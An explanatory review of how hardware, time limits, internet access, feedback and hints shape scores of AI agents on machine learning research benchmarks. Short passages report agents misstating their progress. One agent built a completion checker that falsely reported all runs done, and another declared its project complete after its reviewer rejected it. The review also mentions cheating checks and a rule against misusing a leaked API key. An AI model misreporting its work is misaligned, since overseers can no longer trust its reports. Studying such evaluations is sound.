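# How compute, internet access, feedback and hints affect evaluations of AI agents doing machine learning research

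## What does an evaluation give an agent besides the task?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command or some code, a program executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Researchers have built evaluations that test these agents on machine learning work, such as training an image classifier or speeding up the training of another model. AI companies and safety researchers care about the results because an agent that did this work well could speed up the development of its own successors.

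To do machine learning research, an agent needs a computer for training models and time to work, as well as a problem statement. The evaluation's designers also decide whether the agent can use the internet, what software is installed, whether it sees its score as it works, and how much of a solution it starts with. Any of these decisions can change the score even when the model stays the same, so a published result reflects both the model and the test conditions.

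*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, which does the reasoning, and a scaffold, the program around it. The scaffold gives the model its current context, finds any tool request in the model's output, carries it out, adds the result to the context and repeats. It also handles permissions and compresses the history when it grows too long.

An affordance is a resource or opportunity that the evaluation environment gives the agent, such as a GPU (a kind of processor used to train neural networks), an internet connection, or a tool that reports a score. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance from a model, for instance by improving the prompt or the scaffold. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used both. It gave agents a tool that checked whether an answer file was valid, which is an affordance, and its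 prompts encouraged them to use the tool, which is elicitation. The agents still did not always use it, and they often failed to produce a valid file.

Some evaluations give agents affordances by accident. A few PostTrainBench tasks need a second language model to grade answers, so Rank and colleagues had to leave a working access key for OpenAI's models where the agent could find it. An agent could also use the key to generate training data, so they had to add a written rule against that.

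### One attempt at MLE-bench

A team at OpenAI assembled MLE-bench from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Each competition comes with its description, the data, code that computes the score, and a snapshot of the final human rankings.

In one attempt, an agent entered an easy Kaggle competition to identify cactuses in aerial photographs. A competition counts as easy if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time to train the model. Kaggle often keeps test answers private even after a competition closes, so Chan and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the 17,500 public training examples as a new test set and left the rest for the agent to train on.

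The agent starts inside a container, a self-contained software environment that holds the data and a selection of Python packages for machine learning. The machine has 36 virtual CPUs, 440GB of RAM, about 4TB of disk and one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24GB of memory. The opening prompt tells the agent to train a model and run it on the test examples. It forbids the agent to label those examples by hand or look at other people's solutions. The agent also learns what hardware it has and that its time limit is 24 hours, and the scaffold reports the remaining time at the end of each turn.

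The next steps depend on the scaffold. With AIDE, which did best in the team's tests, the model writes a complete solution, the scaffold runs it for at most nine hours per run, and the model then repairs or improves it. This repeats until the 24 hours are up or the search has produced 500 candidates. The agent can submit its answer file to the format checker any number of times, but the checker reports only whether the file is valid, not how accurate the predictions are. Human entrants on Kaggle can often see how accurate their predictions are on a public leaderboard, up to five times a day.

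When the run ends, the grading code scores the file on the competition's own metric and finds where that score would have placed on Kaggle's Private leaderboard, the final human ranking. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in competitions with a thousand teams or more, and in the top 40% in those with fewer than a hundred. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the 2024 tests, reached 16.9% with AIDE. The team also checked the winning attempts for cheating. One program searched the agents' logs for broken rules, and another compared their code with the top 50 public notebooks for the same competition and flagged anything more than 60% similar.

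One pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). o1-preview also read about 127 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and wrote 15 million. Because a pass takes so much compute, evaluators tend to pick one configuration and test only a few variations on it.

### How each setting can move a score

The most obvious resources an evaluation gives an agent are hardware and time. A faster GPU lets the same script make more passes through the data before the deadline, and one with more memory can hold a bigger model. With more hours, the agent can make more attempts and keep the best one.

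A run from PostTrainBench shows how closely the time limit and the hardware are connected. The agent has ten hours and one H100, a much faster GPU than the A10, to train a small language model for one particular benchmark. In this run the benchmark was a test of short Python programs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began by training on about 203,000 examples. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with the job 38% done and nine hours left according to the progress bar. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, later went up to 30,000, and finished with a model that solved 37.3% of the problems. On a GPU three times as fast, the original plan would have finished in about five hours. The agent would then have submitted a different model, though it is hard to know whether that model would have scored higher.

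Because hardware and time trade off in this way, evaluators need two measures. Wall-clock time is the real time that passes during a run, and GPU-hours are that time multiplied by the number of GPUs in use. PostTrainBench allows 10 GPU-hours per attempt, and MLE-bench allows 24 on a weaker chip.

Internet access lets an agent read documentation and download data. It may also let the agent find a published answer. How much internet access matters depends on what else the agent has. PostTrainBench, for example, supplies no training data, so an agent without internet access would have to create its own.

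Installed software can make a surprising difference to results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on a public contest to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on a machine with eight H100s. By May 2025 contestants had set 21 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. One record came purely from upgrading PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, so the benchmark excludes it. Pretrained models have a similar but larger effect, since an agent that can download a network already trained on millions of images only has to adapt it instead of training one from scratch.

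A score during the run lets the agent compare two versions of its work and keep the better one, but the agent can also fit its choices to the data behind the score. Evaluators therefore distinguish a validation score, computed on data set aside to guide choices, from a test score, computed on data that should not influence them. In MLE-bench, an agent that wants a validation score has to hold back some of its training data. In PostTrainBench, the agent can run a script to get a score on the target benchmark as often as time allows, and its final grade comes from the same benchmark.

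Starter code is working or partial code that the agent receives at the beginning. It saves setup time and prevents many of the failures that can happen before anything runs. A hint is task-specific information about how to solve the problem, beyond the task statement, and a detailed enough hint turns a research question into a programming exercise. In the speedrunning tasks, the agent always starts with the script that held the previous record. Depending on the condition, it may also get hints about the next improvement, in the form of pseudocode, a prose description, a short mock paper, or some combination of these.

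Zhao and colleagues grade the result by the fraction of speedup recovered:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{old}}$ is the training time of the script the agent started from, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time of the next human record, and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is the time of the agent's own script. As a hypothetical example, if the old script takes ten minutes, the human record eight and the agent's script nine, the agent has recovered half of the speedup. An agent that returns the script unchanged gets zero. The human record is the reference solution, a strong known answer that sets the scale of the score. Evaluators usually hide the reference solution from the agent.

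### Four benchmarks side by side

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more than any of the benchmarks described so far. Each agent writes a follow-up to one of 15 computational papers, mostly from physics, chemistry and neighboring fields, with a few on machine learning for science. The agent receives the paper, its code and data, a research direction proposed by one of the paper's authors, and the conditions the graders will apply. There is no time limit. Because agents often stopped before finishing, the evaluators relaunch them for up to five rounds and ask them to review their work so far.

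In the table, "not stated" means that the published description of the experimental setup does not cover the point.

| Setting | MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues) | PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues) | LLM Speedrunning (Zhao and colleagues) | Into the Unknown (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 36 vCPUs, 440GB RAM, one 24GB A10 | One H100 | Eight H100s | Eight H200s for six tasks; 32 vCPUs and no GPU for nine |
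| Time | 24 hours | 10 hours | 60 minutes per script, at most 20 hours per run | No limit; up to five rounds of relaunching |
| Internet | Not stated | Unrestricted | Not stated | Unrestricted |
| Packages and pretrained models | Machine learning packages installed; pretrained models not stated | Common packages installed, others allowed for experiments; agent may fine-tune only the assigned base model | Upgraded PyTorch; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
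| Score during the run | None, only a format check | Yes, on the target benchmark | Training time and prediction error after each script | Not stated; agent knows the grading conditions in advance |
| Starter code | None | None | Script of the previous record | Code and data of the original paper |
| Hints | None | None | None, or up to three kinds | Research direction and the knowledge needed to pursue it |
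| Final grade | Medal threshold on the human leaderboard | Score on the target benchmark | Fraction of speedup recovered | Rubric, applied by an automated judge |

The internet row has a gap for MLE-bench, although Chan and colleagues ask others who report a score on it to say whether the agent had internet access. They call the benchmark an offline version of Kaggle, but that may mean only that grading happens locally.

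Starter code changes what a benchmark measures as well as how hard it is. Lee and colleagues supply the original code so that they can test whether an agent can pursue a new direction, separately from whether it can rebuild old work. In PaperBench, as they describe it, the agent has to replicate a published machine learning paper from scratch and is graded with a rubric that the paper's authors helped to write. Supplying the original code there would leave little to test, because rebuilding the work is the whole task.

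### Two purposes of an evaluation

The right settings depend on what the evaluator wants to know. One purpose is to find out the most a model can do. Chan and colleagues suggest this use when they propose MLE-bench as a measure for documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The serious mistake in that setting is to underestimate the model. If an agent fails with a slow GPU and no internet connection, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or only the resources.

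The other purpose is to predict what a model will do with the machines, rules and deadlines of a particular workplace. For this purpose, an evaluator can give too much help as well as too little, since an agent with more help than it would have on the job will look too good. Lee and colleagues lean toward this purpose. They asked the scientists behind each paper what computing resources the work needed, and they allowed internet access because researchers look things up as they work.

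Cost also limits how much compute an evaluation gives an agent. Rank and colleagues chose a budget of ten hours on one GPU because it made large-scale evaluation practical. They acknowledge that this does not resemble the timelines or multi-machine setups of real post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The resulting score may fall short of the model's best, and it comes from conditions that few laboratories would work under.

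The speedrunning tasks can test either implementation or discovery, depending on the hints. With pseudocode, they test how well an agent can implement an improvement that someone else has already found. Without hints, the agent has to find an improvement itself, starting from the same script that human contestants had when they looked for the next record. A laboratory that wants an agent to discover new improvements has no pseudocode to give it, so a high score with hints would be a poor predictor of whether the agent will make discoveries. Such a score would be a reasonable basis for expecting the agent to reproduce other people's published results.

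## Do more and faster GPUs raise scores?

Better hardware can mean a GPU with more memory, a faster GPU, or several GPUs that run experiments at the same time.

A training job crashes if the GPU doesn't have enough memory to hold the model's weights, the values needed to update them and a batch of data. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reached 94.1% accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, by fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights on an H200 GPU. At the usual two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 28GB, which fits in the H200's 141GB of memory but not in the 24GB of the A10 that MLE-bench supplies.

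Faster GPUs and extra GPUs can both let an agent run more experiments. A faster GPU helps any agent that spends most of its time waiting for training to finish, but a second GPU helps only when a program sends it work.

### The 2024 test on MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether hardware affected agents' results on MLE-bench, and whether agents would adapt to it, for instance by training smaller models when there was no GPU. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold on three hardware setups. The agent won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with the standard single A10, and 10.2% with two A10s. The standard errors were 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 percentage points, so the results are hard to tell apart.

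The team read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU, which explains why adding it did not raise the medal rate. It is harder to explain why removing the only GPU did not lower the rate. GPT-4o may have won most of its medals in competitions where a small model trained on the machine's 36 virtual CPUs was good enough. The medal rate also would not reflect any improvement too small to earn a bronze medal.

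The test was also small. The team ran the no-GPU and two-GPU setups three times on each of the 75 competitions, or 225 attempts per setup, and the results differed by only two or three medals. A test this size could miss a real gain of several points. The result is decent evidence that this agent ignored its hardware, but only weak evidence about how GPUs affect agents that use them.

### Eight workers with a GPU each

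*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold built to keep many GPUs busy. A central program stores candidate solutions and their scores. Eight workers, each an agent with its own H200, 12 CPU cores and 120GB of RAM, improve on these solutions in parallel. When a worker becomes free, the central program picks an earlier solution, favoring those with high scores, and the worker edits it, runs experiments and submits a new version. About 15% of the time, the worker gets two earlier solutions to combine. Workers don't wait for each other, so one slow training job doesn't delay the other seven. *AIRA2* calls this evolution because good solutions get more descendants.

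They tested the scaffold on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. Their main measure was percentile rank:

$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1} \times 100$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries on the leaderboard and $R$ is the agent's place, so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. This measure reflects progress that the medal rate does not, such as a climb from the 5th percentile to the 55th.

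To find out what the GPUs contributed, the researchers ran the scaffold with one, four and eight workers, all using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They also ran eight workers without evolution, where each worker started every attempt without access to earlier solutions and the scaffold submitted the best result any worker produced. The table gives mean percentile ranks with one standard error.

| Setup | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | GPU-hours used in 24 hours |
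|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 | 24 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 76.5 ± 3.4 | 96 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 | 192 |
| 8 GPUs, no evolution | 54.7 ± 3.6 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 ± 3.5 | 192 |

After 24 hours, runs with eight GPUs scored 15 points higher than runs with one, and the medal rate had risen from 41.1% to 57.8%. Almost all of the gain came with the first four GPUs. Going from four to eight added 0.6 points at 24 hours and nothing at 72 hours.

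Eight GPUs without evolution scored 7.2 points higher than a single GPU with evolution after 24 hours, but only 1.7 points higher after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel workers that share nothing mostly reach the single-GPU result sooner, and that extra GPUs raise the final score only when workers can build on each other's solutions. The numbers fit this conclusion, but cleanly separating the two effects would also require a run with one GPU and no evolution.

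A single row of the table requires about 52,000 GPU-hours, because each of the thirty competitions is run three times on eight GPUs for 72 hours.

AIRA2's best score after 24 hours was 81.5, and the extra GPUs account for less than half of its lead over AIRA-dojo, an earlier scaffold by several of the same researchers. On one GPU with Gemini 3.0 Pro, AIRA-dojo scored 39.5 and AIRA2 scored 56.8, so the other changes to the scaffold added about 17 points, if the two ran on comparable chips. Seven more GPUs added 15 points, and switching to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro added almost 10. One of the other changes was a hidden scoring procedure. When the team removed it from the eight-GPU version, the score fell to 56.8, the same as AIRA2's score on one GPU.

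An agent can also do well on one GPU. CobraAgent, a competing system that used Gemini 3.1 models, reached a percentile rank of 72.7 in 24 hours on one GPU. It won medals in 78.9% of attempts, compared with 72.2% for AIRA2 with eight GPUs and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 15 points aren't purely a GPU effect either, because each extra worker also adds CPU cores, RAM and another agent. Eight workers therefore do roughly eight times as much reasoning and coding as one. In competitions where training is quick, the extra agents may well matter more than the extra GPUs.

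In one AIRA2 run, an agent noticed that it had unused compute, which GPT-4o had apparently failed to do. The task was to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, and a new idea had just made the score worse. The agent checked the logs and found that training had used 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and that the model was still improving when training stopped. It kept the idea and trained a larger model for longer, which raised the solution to a bronze medal. Later refinements raised it to gold. The system's developers selected this single case, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this.

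### Splitting the same GPU-hours differently

In 24 hours, one GPU supplies 24 GPU-hours and eight GPUs supply 192, so a comparison at equal wall-clock time gives the larger setup eight times as much compute. In a comparison at equal compute, the eight GPUs would run for only three hours to match the single GPU's 24.

The setup with eight GPUs scored 59.9 after three hours, and the setup with one GPU scored 56.8 after 24 hours. The 3.1-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, so the two setups seem to perform about equally well with 24 GPU-hours. The eight-GPU setup finished 21 hours sooner, though.

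Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the gap grows with the budget, to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. They think a search that explores many lines at once is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. A single GPU takes six days to use 144 GPU-hours, so the 7.5-point figure presumably comes from longer runs than the 72-hour ones in the table.

They also fitted a formula to their results, in which $N$ is the number of workers and $t$ is the time in hours:

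$$P(N,t) = 100 \cdot \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \cdot \log(\gamma t + 1) \cdot \log(\beta N + 1)$$

Because of the logarithms, each additional hour or worker raises the score less than the one before, and the fraction keeps the score below 100. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best fit has $\alpha = 0.973$, $\beta = 4.854$ and $\gamma = 2.631$. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 57.4 for one GPU after 24 hours and 73.8 for eight, close to the measured 56.8 and 71.8.

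The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of $C$ GPU-hours. It treats $\gamma t$ and $\beta N$ in exactly the same way, so when $N \cdot t = C$ is fixed, the score is highest where the two are equal. Solving for the number of workers gives:

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma C}{\beta}}$$

For 24 GPU-hours, the predicted best number of GPUs is 3.6, which rounds to four GPUs running for six hours each. The predicted score for that setup is 61.0, compared with 59.6 for eight GPUs over three hours and 57.4 for one GPU over 24 hours. The best number of GPUs grows with the square root of the compute budget, so a budget four times as large calls for twice as many GPUs, each running for twice as long.

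The exact numbers depend on the model. With the constants fitted for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best way to divide 24 GPU-hours would be two GPUs for 12 hours. That fit predicts a score of about 62 for eight GPUs after three hours, but the measured score was 71.7, so it is unreliable for short runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also say that the advantage of parallel workers is specific to their scaffold and may not hold for others.

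Neither they nor Chan and colleagues compared a slower GPU with a faster one, but AIRA2's results over time allow a rough estimate. If training takes up nearly all of a run, a GPU three times as fast does about as much in 24 hours as the original does in 72. AIRA2's single-GPU score rose from 56.8 at 24 hours to 63.5 at 72, which suggests that tripling the speed would add up to about seven points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a faster GPU doesn't shorten the time the agent spends waiting for the language model or for work on the CPU.

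### Two findings that seem to say compute doesn't matter

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, three times on each of 18 machine learning tasks. Over the 324 runs, they found no significant association between an agent's final improvement and either the number of tokens it used (rank correlation −0.005, p = 0.94) or wall-clock time (−0.094, p = 0.09). A rank correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The agent that used the most tokens came fifth out of six, and the one that used the fewest came fourth.

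The experiment didn't vary the compute on offer, so this result doesn't show whether more compute would help. Every run had the same budget of 100 experiments, and Zou and colleagues chose tasks where one experiment takes less than 40 minutes on one GPU. More GPUs would help mainly by allowing more experiments, and that number was fixed. The agents' average run times were also similar, between 27 and 32 hours.

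The correlation also mixes very different tasks. On one task, every agent's improvement covered at least 79% of the possible score range, and on another none got past 6%. Differences this large between tasks can easily hide a modest effect of compute within each task. The finding does support Zou and colleagues' narrower point that, with a fixed number of experiments, the choice of experiments matters more than the amount spent.

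Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) come closer to a direct test in *ResearchGym*. Their benchmark takes five award-winning machine learning papers from 2025 and removes each paper's proposed method. An agent then tries to beat the remaining baselines. They resumed their GPT-5 agent's best run on each task with 12 more hours and another $10 for model calls. Most runs leveled off, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

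This result comes from five resumed runs, one for each task, with the same model and the same single A100 GPU. It is sometimes taken to suggest that extra compute hardly raises scores, but the runs tested more time and more spending on model calls, and the agent never had a second or faster GPU.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested parallel work by giving the agent a tool for starting several training jobs and checking on them later. The agent averaged 0.13, compared with 0.39 in the ordinary runs, on a scale where 1 means matching the original paper's method. On three of the five tasks, it produced no valid result for the main measure. In a reinforcement learning task, it started three jobs, found their logs empty, assumed they had failed and canceled all three after 52 minutes.

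These jobs had to share one GPU, so the test mostly measured whether the agent could manage several jobs at once. AIRA2's agents didn't have to do this, because the central program handed out the work and each agent handled one solution on its own GPU. This difference may explain why parallel work helped in one study and hurt in the other, although the models and tasks also differed. It also suggests that adding GPUs to a machine and leaving the agent to organize them would be a poor test of how much the extra hardware can help.

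### Short pilot experiments

An agent can also get more out of scarce GPU time by choosing better experiments. Foster and colleagues tested this with AIRA-dojo on 20 machine learning tasks, with one H200 for 24 hours per run. Normally, the scaffold writes one candidate solution at a time and runs it. In their version, it writes 15 candidates, a language model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner gets a full run.

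They tried two ways of judging the candidates. In one, the model only read the plans, the code and the results of earlier solutions. In the other, it first ran pilot experiments on a GPU. These were small versions of the full training job, with less data or fewer passes through it, and their running time counted toward the same 24 hours.

On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the average score was 0.684 without selection, 0.711 with reading alone and 0.729 with pilots. Both selection methods reached 0.684 in about 15 hours, saving roughly nine hours of H200 time. The improvement over no selection was barely statistically significant.

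A separate test with GPT-5 measured how often the judge picked the better of two candidates, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| How the judge decided | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Reading only | 64.7% |
| Pilot experiments, 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| Pilot experiments, 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| Pilot experiments, 4 hours | 84.0% |

The first five minutes of pilot experiments added about 14 percentage points. Extending the pilots to four hours added only 5.5 more, so Foster and colleagues kept them to five minutes in the full runs.

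The first 14 points can't all be credited to the GPU, because a judge that can run code can also catch a bug or a badly formatted file without one. Still, the pattern is useful for setting a compute budget, since a small amount of GPU time in the right place produced most of the gain.

### Memory and CPU limits

Hardware other than GPUs can also limit a run. In the MLE-bench runs, Chan and colleagues saw agents give commands that overloaded the disk or RAM, so the system killed the process and the run ended early.

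Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much limits on memory and CPU can affect scores. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. Each task comes with a recommended amount of CPU and memory. The software that runs each task's container has two settings for these resources, the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic at first set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt.

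The team then ran the benchmark under six configurations, from this strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one (p < 0.01), and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the higher score. Raising resources from the strict limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising resources further cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain.

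Some solutions only work with plenty of memory. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard Python data science packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in library, which works under either limit. A tight limit therefore rewards lean solutions, while a generous one also rewards good use of heavy tools.

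Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects. With five times the usual RAM, the success rate over 227 problems was 1.54 percentage points higher. One would expect a smaller effect, because SWE-bench tasks use less memory.

The experiments used coding tasks rather than research tasks and didn't vary GPUs, so there is no reason to expect the same 6-point difference on a machine learning benchmark. Both effects should still appear there, because an agent can lose a run to a brief memory spike or find that a larger model or dataset won't fit at all.

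To separate the effects, Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit above the guaranteed amount, high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that scores at the two levels stay within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met these conditions. A research benchmark would need its own measurement of the right margin, because training jobs can use far more memory than most coding tasks.

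## Do agents use the time they are given, and does telling them the time left help?

An evaluator can also give an agent more hours on the same machine, as three teams have done on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-4o with AIDE from 24 hours to 100. Hambardzumyan and colleagues let AIRA2 run for 72 hours on its eight GPUs. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) doubled the time for an agent that keeps a list of problems that seem to limit its score and tests one possible fix at a time.

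| Agent | Measure | Competitions | Standard limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with AIDE (2024) | Medal rate | 75 | 8.7% at 24 hours | 11.8% at 100 hours |
| AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Mean percentile rank | 30 | 81.5 at 24 hours | 83.1 at 72 hours |
| Pro² Agent (2026) | Medal rate | 75 | 70.7% at 24 hours | 76.0% at 48 hours |

Giving GPT-4o 100 hours per competition on MLE-bench instead of 24 raised every score, but not by much for the extra computing. A full run took 7,500 GPU-hours instead of 1,800, and GPT-4o won medals in about two more competitions. Chan and colleagues also graded the agent's best solution from each hour. GPT-4o won a good number of medals in the first couple of hours and then added more slowly. The count sometimes fell because AIDE chooses its best solution imperfectly and can replace a medal-winning solution with a worse one. The team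 also raised the cap on candidate solutions from 500 to 5,000, so the longer time limit may not explain all of the improvement.

Pro² Agent's gain is also only a few medals, from 53 of 75 competitions (70.7%) to 57 (76.0%). These figures are consistent with a single attempt at each competition, and two such runs could easily differ by a few medals through luck.

The three gains can't be ranked on one scale, because medal rate and percentile rank can move very differently. In a competition with a thousand teams or more, an agent that climbs from the 60th percentile to the 85th gains 25 points of percentile rank but no medal, while one that climbs from the 89th to the 91st gains two points and a bronze. The two gains in medal rate are also hard to compare, because GPT-4o started from a much lower rate than Pro² Agent. GPT-4o's gain of 3.1 points increased its medals by over a third, but was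 only about 3% of the medals it had been missing. Pro² Agent's gain of 5.3 points increased its medals by 8%, and was 18% of those it had been missing. The three tests also multiplied the time by different amounts and used different models, scaffolds and hardware.

Extra hours can also be spent on separate attempts instead of one long run. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o six separate 24-hour attempts at each competition, at least one attempt won a medal in 17.0% of competitions, compared with 11.8% for the single 100-hour run. The comparison favors the separate attempts, since they took 144 hours in total and the grader picked the best one using the final test score. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o often settled on a poor approach early, and that starting over could help it more than another day of refinement.

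### Agents that stop early

A longer time limit doesn't help an agent that stops early. In the 2024 tests, Chan and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in two general-purpose scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands. They told the agents to keep improving their scores for the full 24 hours, but the agents tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE avoids this by continuing to ask the model for improvements.

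GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. Early stopping probably explains part of this gap, but AIDE's developers also designed it for Kaggle competitions, and MLAB often filled the model's context by opening files thousands of lines long. Agents in all three scaffolds planned their time badly. They knew their time limit but rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run.

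Newer models also stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers and asked it to write a conference paper on each. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the tables of data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24. The agents could check all three budgets at any time, and the logs show that they did so often.

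The personas agent used just over a third of its budget for model calls, and the tables agent used about 40%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The agents also cut exploration short. Kirgis and colleagues saw this in trial runs, so they added a rule that the agent could not start writing its paper for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. Even with this rule, the personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and the tables agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

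Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from human data. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, far more than a person could. Such a misjudgment would explain why an agent with seven hours left acts as if it had almost none, although this can't be confirmed from the logs.

The unused time may not have lowered the quality of the papers. By the first deadline, both agents had submitted drafts and listed their next steps, so the team granted the extra 24 hours. The personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method on three GPUs, and the method failed. The tables agent revised its draft, got another "Weak Reject" from its automated reviewer and stopped with two hours left. The human experts who rejected both papers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more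 time would have helped.

In a later run, the agent instead used up its money too quickly. To check whether the scaffold was at fault, the team repeated the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. An outer loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left, and gave it a review of its draft by another copy of the model. The agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The model, the scaffold and the restarts all changed at once, so the run can't show which of them caused the overspending, but keeping an agent at work clearly doesn't guarantee that it will divide its budget sensibly.

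### Restarting the agent

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues restart any agent that stops, a method software engineers call a Ralph Wiggum loop. The restarts end after five rounds, or sooner if the agent judges its submission complete.

This leaves the decision with the agent, and the agents were poor judges. Only one of the 135 submissions contained everything the task required. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that in 58 the agent was too easily satisfied by its own checks. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two sizes but left four of them out of the script that launched the jobs. It then wrote a completion checker based on that script instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews. More restarts would not have fixed this, because the agent believed it had finished.

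It is hard to say how much the loop added, because there was no comparison group without restarts. Lee and colleagues did check whether longer runs were associated with better submissions. They used Somers' D, which here is the share of pairs of runs in which the longer run passed more of the grading rubric, minus the share in which it passed less. When they compared different agents on the same paper, D was −0.32 for the task-specific part of the rubric, so longer runs tended to pass less of it. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and passed 52% of those items, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically ran for 2.9 hours and passed 75%.

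This mostly reflects which models are slow. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different papers, they found no clear relationship (D = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.14). Harder papers may take longer and produce worse submissions, which could hide a benefit from extra time.

According to a PostTrainBench leaderboard note cited by Kirgis and colleagues, someone manually prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. If another model stopped after three of its ten hours and nobody prompted it, part of the gap between the two scores would be due to the prompting.

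### Visible budgets

Evaluators can tell an agent about its time in several ways. They can give it a visible clock to check whenever it wants, as in the Kirgis runs, or send it reminders of the time left, as MLE-bench did at the end of each turn. They can also order it to continue after it decides to stop, or give it a false figure for the time left to change how it plans.

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, tested agents with a visible budget in dollars. The agent's job is to improve a smaller language model by changing its training data, its training settings and the scaffold around it. It pays for training, model calls and test runs out of a $500 budget. Each call reports its cost, the agent can check its balance at any time, and paid work stops when the money runs out. Each of six models did this once on each of five benchmarks, for a total budget of $2,500. The score is the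 average share of the gap between the starting result and a perfect result that the agent closed.

| Model running the agent | Spent | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76% | 0.481 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83% | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 44% | 0.434 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 54% | 0.409 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34% | 0.332 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6% | 0.208 |

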